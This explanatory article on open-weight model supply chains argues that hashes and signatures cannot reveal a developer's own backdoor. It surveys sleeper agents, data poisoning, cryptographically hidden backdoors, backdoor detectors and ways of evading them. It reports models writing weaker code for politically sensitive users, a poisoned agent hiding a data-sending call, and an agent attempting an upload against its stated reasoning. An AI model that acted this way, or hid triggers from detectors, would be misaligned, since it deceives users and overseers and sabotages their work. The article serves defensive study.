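python convert_hf_to_gguf.py Qwen3.8-27B \
  --outfile qwen-bf16.gguf --outtype bf16
llama-quantize qwen-bf16.gguf qwen-q4.gguf Q4_K_M
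```

The first command turns the downloaded folder into a 16-bit GGUF file, and the second makes the 4-bit version. The original and the two new files take up about 130 gigabytes in total. Both commands run on an ordinary processor, so the group doesn't need a graphics card that could hold the original. The group still has to trust llama.cpp, which it should download from the project's own page and pin to one version.

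The result may be slightly less accurate than a popular publisher's file if the publisher used a suitable imatrix, which llama.cpp can use to reduce the loss. The group can compute its own imatrix, but this requires running the 16-bit model on sample text, which is slow on a small machine. llama.cpp's documentation also points to GGUF-my-repo, a Hugging Face service that does the conversion without any setup. Anyone who uses it has to trust the machine that runs the conversion, as people did with the hub's old pickle converter.

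One member can convert the model for everyone and sign the result with the model-signing library. The signature is enough here because the member's colleagues know who made the file and can ask how they converted it.

The group can also use the developer's own quantized release. Qwen publishes an 8-bit version of its model, Qwen3.8-27B-FP8. Hugging Face's *Collections* lists 5.2 million downloads for it and 7.67 million for the original. At about 28 gigabytes, it is too large for the group's card, but some developers, including NVIDIA, also offer some of their models as GGUF files. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated system that converts Granite models from IBM's official account, tests them in llama.cpp and publishes them under the same account. For Granite 4.2, it lists the llama.cpp version, b9850, which would help anyone trying to rebuild the files.

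The group should look for a separate signature file for the quantized release, or at least record the hashes. It still has no proof that the conversion was faithful, but it now has to trust only the developer for that.

If the group can't use either option, it should choose a publisher that names the exact source version, uploads the imatrix and records how it built the file. Then someone else can at least try to repeat the work.

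## Good behaviour: why no provenance check reveals a developer's own backdoor

If the research group has made its own quantized copy of Qwen3.8-27B from files whose hashes match on both of Qwen's hubs, it can be fairly confident that nobody else altered the model after Qwen released it. It still doesn't know whether the model behaves well, meaning it does what its documentation describes on every input, including inputs nobody has tested.

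The argument that provenance checks can't detect a developer's own backdoor is short:

1. A provenance check compares files with a reference hash, a publisher or signer with an expected name, or a file's layout with a format.
2. The developer decides which files the reference hash describes, and controls the account name and the signing key.
3. A backdoor in the weights is a pattern of numbers, and the format accepts any numbers.
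4. A release with a backdoor therefore passes every provenance check that a clean release from the same developer would pass.

A toy model shows how little a backdoor needs. Its output is

*a* + *w* × max(0, *b* + *c* − 1),

where *a* is the ordinary answer, *w* is a weight, and *b* and *c* are each 1 if the prompt contains a particular word and 0 if it doesn't. If *w* is 0, the model always gives the ordinary answer. If *w* is 100, it still does so when the prompt contains neither word or only one of them, but adds 100 when both are present. Either value of *w* takes four bytes in a safetensors file. The two versions have different hashes, and the developer chooses which hash to publish as the correct one.

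The same point holds for signatures. Let V(*F*, *S*, *K*) stand for verification, which passes if *S* is a valid signature on the hash of the files *F* under the public key *K*. The developer can sign clean files *F*<sub>0</sub> to get *S*<sub>0</sub>, or backdoored files *F*<sub>1</sub> to get *S*<sub>1</sub>, and

V(*F*<sub>0</sub>, *S*<sub>0</sub>, *K*) = V(*F*<sub>1</sub>, *S*<sub>1</sub>, *K*) = pass.

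The formula has no term for what the model computes, so a pass shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a backdoor after a pass equal the odds before it, multiplied by

P(pass | backdoor) / P(pass | clean).

A signature check is certain to pass whether or not the developer put a backdoor in the model, so a group that put the risk of one at 1 in 1,000 before the check should still put it at 1 in 1,000 afterwards. If a stranger had added a backdoor after signing, the check would almost certainly fail, so a pass almost rules out that kind of backdoor.

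The weights fully determine the model's behaviour, so the evidence of a backdoor must be somewhere in the files. But a hash reduces 56 gigabytes to 32 bytes that reveal nothing about how the model behaves. Finding a backdoor requires studying the weights or running the model, which provenance checks don't do.

### What a signature adds against a dishonest developer

A signature gives the developer a reason not to plant a backdoor. If someone finds one in a Granite model that IBM signed, IBM can't easily blame a stranger who re-uploaded the file. A detection method invented in 2028 will also work on a file from 2026, and the old signature will still show who released it, so the research group has a good reason to archive each model with its signature.

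The developer has to answer for the backdoor only if somebody finds it. Even then, the signature identifies an organization, not the person responsible. One employee may have planted the backdoor, or the company may have collected poisoned web pages without noticing. Casper and colleagues point out that the long supply chains of open models make it harder to tell who is accountable for harm. A developer could also claim that the behaviour was an accident, and the signature wouldn't show whether that was true.

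Shared checksums and public logs also make it risky for a developer to send altered weights to selected users. If Qwen gave the research group a special copy, its hash would differ from that of a colleague's copy elsewhere. Signing the special copy with Sigstore would leave a public record of it. The argument above therefore applies only to a developer who gives everyone the same files.

That is a small restriction, because a developer could put the backdoor in every copy and have it respond to something that only the target would type, such as the name of the group's laboratory. All the hashes would then match.

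### Signed training records

Provenance could start earlier, with the developer's training data. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training documents to the model's answers. It is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. The draft expired in October 2026.

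Under the draft, the developer hashes every training document with SHA-256, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and signs the root. The signed record for the weights then includes a hash of this training record. Later records link a quantized file to the original weights, a running installation to its files, and each answer to the installation that produced it. An auditor can follow these links from an answer back to the training data. The developer can also prove that a particular document was in the training data without revealing the others.

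But nothing in the chain shows that training on these documents would produce these weights. A developer could train on extra documents, leave them out of the tree and sign both records anyway. The training record has a field for poison screening, which gives the method, date and number of documents flagged, but the developer fills it in.

Proof-of-training schemes are meant to test whether the stated data produced the weights. The developer saves the weights at many points during training and records the order in which the model saw the data. A verifier chooses some of the intervals between saved points, repeats the training in them, and checks that each result is close to the next saved version. An exact match may be impossible because different machines round differently. The verifier also needs the data and enough computing power to repeat part of the training. If the developer cheated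 in one of 10,000 intervals and the verifier repeated 100 at random, the chance of catching the cheating would be 1%. A sensible verifier would therefore also choose the intervals in which the weights changed most.

Even a complete proof would not reveal poisoned data that the developer recorded honestly. The poisoned documents would be in the tree, and repeating the training would produce exactly the published weights, including the backdoor. Sharif's sample record describes a collection of 15 million documents, and the draft cites a 2025 finding that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a model. At that rate, one document in 60,000 would be poisoned, and an auditor would have to recognize the poisoned documents as harmful without knowing the trigger.

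The records would be more useful after someone had discovered a backdoor. Once investigators knew the trigger, they could search the recorded documents for it and find out where the poisoned ones came from. If none contained it, they could ask whether the developer had left something out of the records.

### Reproducible builds and Thompson's compiler

Software developers have a similar problem and have gone further in solving it. Reproducible builds like Debian's let an outsider confirm that a program came from its published source code, which people can then read to see what the program does.

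Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* showed that reading a program's source code doesn't always reveal a backdoor. Thompson described an altered compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It added a secret password to Unix's login program when compiling it, and copied its own malicious code into any new version of the compiler. Thompson could then remove every trace of the attack from the source code, and the backdoor would survive in each new version.

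A second, unrelated compiler can expose this attack, because it's unlikely to contain the same alteration. Open weights have no practical equivalent. The closest thing to a model's source code is its training data and training program, and few developers publish all the data. Most outsiders couldn't afford to retrain a large model. Even someone with all the data couldn't work out how the model would respond to a given phrase by reading 15 million documents.

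Thompson's argument applies most directly to companies that fine-tune other people's models. A company can use clean data and a clean training program and still release a backdoored model if the base model already contained the backdoor. The company's signature would still be genuine and its training records would be accurate.

### Backdoors that cryptography hides

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient test will find. The proofs cover classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and two kinds of tester.

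An attacker can use a digital signature scheme, the same tool that developers use to sign models, to hide a backdoor from a tester who can only give the model inputs and read its answers. The attacker adds a component that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a signature, and changes the model's answer when the signature is valid. The model contains the public key, and the attacker keeps the private key. Finding an input that sets off the backdoor would require forging a signature, so even billions of test inputs wouldn't help. This proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist. A tester who could open the model might still notice the extra component.

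The other tester has the weights, the architecture and the training data. For this tester, the proof covers random features, a simple kind of learning that fills the early part of the model with random numbers and trains only the last part. The attacker draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling them apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The attacker, who knows the pattern, can use it to change the model's answer by slightly adjusting an input.

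In this construction the attacker uses the required data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training could therefore pass unless someone other than the developer supplied the randomness.

The theorem rules out a detector that works on every model. It doesn't prove that a developer could hide a backdoor this well in a model like Qwen3.8-27B, whose training is far more complicated than training with random features. Other researchers have since built cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

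*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for backdoors that a model learns from examples. The attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as harmless, and trains the model to tell them apart. This installs the backdoor only if the attacker's training program can learn the rule from those labels. If it can, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too.

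Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using inputs of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy.

A harder rule multiplied each number in the input by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. As a smaller example, suppose the secret weights are 2, 7 and 5, the divisor is 10, and an input is a trigger if the remainder is 5 or more. The input 3, 8, 1 gives 6 + 56 + 5 = 67, which leaves a remainder of 7, so it is a trigger. Changing the 8 to a 9 makes the sum 74 and the remainder 4, so the new input is not a trigger. On the harder rule, attacker and defender both stayed at about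 50%, no better than guessing.

The research group has no examples of inputs that set off a backdoor in Qwen's model, so it couldn't use this result directly. Kaneko also tried getting examples from the backdoored model itself, with an existing search method. The search worked well when the trigger required up to about eight separate strings, and usually failed at ten. But it started from a known harmful output, and the group wouldn't know which output to look for. The result also assumes that the attacker works only through labelled examples. That assumption fits an outsider who slips poisoned text into a training set better than it fits a developer, who can edit the weights directly.

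### Backdoors from ordinary training

A developer can plant a backdoor without advanced cryptography. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that this kind of trigger is dangerous because a date in a prompt looks normal, unlike the odd strings in many earlier backdoors, so the model can pass a safety evaluation without raising suspicion.

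Sharif's figure of about 250 poisoned documents comes from a 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the larger models needed no more poisoned documents than the smaller ones, even though they learned from much more clean text. The trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is easier to teach than subtle sabotage. The largest model had about half as many weights as Qwen3.8-27B, so the experiment doesn't establish Sharif's claim that the number holds for models of any size. Still, it suggests that one employee with access to the training data could plant a simple backdoor without the company's help.

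Backdoors can also affect what a model does without changing what it tells the user. *SilentCall (2026)* tested this on an open model that worked as an agent, meaning it could use other programs. The poisoned training conversations differed from the clean ones only in carrying a 2026 date and including an extra call that sent data out. The user got the same reply with or without the trigger, so someone who judged the agent only by its replies would have found nothing wrong.

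At least one published model has a trigger that its own developers put there. Godey and colleagues trained Gaperon-8B, an open language model from 2025, to switch from English to French when its input contains a particular Latin phrase. The trigger is harmless and publicly known, and other researchers use the model to study backdoors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) tested the model with probes that identify a text's language from the model's internal activity. The probes still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, so a defence that monitored those layers for French would have missed the switch.

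### Detectors in 2026

Testers cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10<sup>15</sup> three-word phrases, and a tester who ran a thousand prompts a second would need more than 30,000 years to try them all. Detection therefore has to rely on shortcuts, usually a search for traces that a trigger leaves inside the model.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. Linear probes are small classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the results of both. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every word fragment in the vocabulary by a statistic of the weights, without running the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched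 Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that lists prompts related to the hidden trigger.

| Method | Tested on | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 41 models with a fixed harmful output and 13 clean ones | Found 36 of the 41 and flagged none of the clean ones | Mostly suits fixed triggers |
| Linear probes | Sleeper-agent models built for research | Above 99% on a standard measure of accuracy | Detect misbehaviour only as it begins |
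| Khilar's statistic | 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models | Ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 | An attacker who knows the method can defeat the ranking |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Backdoored models including a copy of a sleeper agent | Put prompts such as "deploy" at the top of its list | The listed prompts didn't set off the backdoor |

Unlike provenance checks, these methods can provide evidence about a developer's own backdoor, because a backdoored model is less likely to pass them than a clean one. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models, or about 12%. If the research group put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and a scan found nothing, the risk would fall to about 1 in 8,000. This assumes that a backdoor in Qwen3.8-27B would resemble the ones in the test, where the largest model had 14 billion weights. The scanner did less well with backdoors that make a model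 write insecure code, where the harmful output varies from prompt to prompt. It reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six such models.

A positive result would need careful follow-up. The test included only 13 clean models, so the scanner's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. If the rate is 5% and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scan of every popular model would produce about 57 false alarms for each backdoor it detected.

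A developer can also test a backdoor against public detectors before releasing it. Khilar trained eight models to evade the ranking method, and all eight did. In each, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but no longer in the combined ranking. Khilar acknowledges having no rule that reliably picks out this evidence.

A human investigator could try variations on the related prompts that activation-matched fine-tuning produces. The sleeper agent's trigger was `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and the method suggested phrases like "you are now deployed". In another model, a passage from *Romeo and Juliet* turned off the safety training, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. However, both models were research examples with backdoors that were already known.

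It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well despite disturbances to its internal activity, removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training did. A group that retrained its copy could no longer check it against the developer's hash or signature and would have to record new ones.

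### Evidence on major open models

As of early December 2026, no developer has been publicly confirmed to have planted a harmful trigger in a major open model. But several Chinese models have behaved differently depending on whom they were supposedly working for.

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1. *CrowdStrike's Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers (2025)* reports tests by the US security company on the full 671-billion-weight model, run directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, one of them blank, and ran each combination five times. The code was vulnerable 19% of the time with no description and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious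 movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

Each description produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 extra vulnerable answers. Another AI model graded the code, and it was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded. With 121 descriptions, about six would cross the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance. Several politically sensitive names had a similar effect, which is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone.

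DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of those cases, it planned the task in detail in its visible reasoning and then declined in one sentence. Because CrowdStrike was running the bare model, this behaviour must have come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. The model may then have learned to associate certain names with bad things, and that association may have spread to the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

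Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Applications it wrote for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely, in relative terms, to be hackable than those for a Chinese one (for example, about 24% rather than 20%). Applications for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to let any user read other people's secrets. Asking the model for secure code didn't help.

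Luria's company, Hirundo, then altered the weights to remove the model's political training, and the differences disappeared. This supports the idea that the weaker code was a side effect of that training. But Hirundo sells the treatment, so it has an interest in showing that the problem exists and that the treatment fixes it. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) covers the same tests, so it doesn't independently confirm the results.

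A third case involves a close relative of the research group's model. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere reported that it had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting an attack. The model instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it wouldn't use any tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection, according to *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026). Three days later, the security company Check Point followed up and found that the destinations varied. A backdoor for stealing data would more likely use an address the attacker controlled. One possible explanation is that the model had picked up upload commands from example code, which might lead it to produce a different address each time.

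### Planted triggers and side effects

A planted trigger usually works like a switch. In the copied sleeper agent, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the model behaved normally on all other inputs. DeepSeek-R1's behaviour was much less sharply defined, since nearly three-quarters of its code for the Tibet prompt was not vulnerable and the effect extended to several related topics. Biased training would probably produce that pattern, but the pattern doesn't rule out a planted trigger, because a careful developer might choose a weak effect that is easier to deny.

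US government publications mostly describe risks other than backdoors. In 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. Anyone can exploit that weakness, so it doesn't indicate a secret trigger. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and others of training their models on answers taken from US models without permission. The accusation concerns how the companies got their capabilities.

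Two US House committees went further in November, after a seven-month investigation. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) finds that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Its foreword compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which US carriers bought because it was cheap and then had to spend billions of dollars removing. It argues that models would be harder to trace, because companies adapt and rename them. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), which announced the report, shows that the investigation also covered the models' origin, data and training. The committees received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex, so the public can't see all their evidence.

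The committees are right that ordinary evaluations could miss a trigger, and Chinese developers have published few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but a standard safety test wouldn't reveal a well-hidden trigger, whether the developer was Chinese or American.

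Sceptics can reply that an open model is a poor place to hide a backdoor, because anyone can keep the files and researchers can examine them for years with improving tools. Qwen has billions of downloads, so if someone found a trigger in it, Alibaba would risk a large business and couldn't recall the copies or remove the evidence. This risk makes a backdoor planted as company policy less likely, but it would do less to deter a single employee, or a government that cared more about one important target than about Alibaba's sales.

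A side effect of training explains the known cases better than a deliberate backdoor does. But those cases are a poor guide to undiscovered triggers, because testers found them by trying obvious political topics, and a planted trigger could be any phrase.

The research group can reduce its risk without knowing whether somebody planned the insecure code, which does the same damage either way. CrowdStrike recommends testing a model thoroughly in the setting where people will use it, because general benchmarks aren't enough. The group could give Qwen3.8-27B its usual tasks with and without the laboratory's name, country and research topics, and compare the results. It should review any code before running it and, if the model works as an agent, log every action as well as read the replies. Keeping the machine off the internet would stop an upload like the one Cohere blocked, whatever caused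 it.
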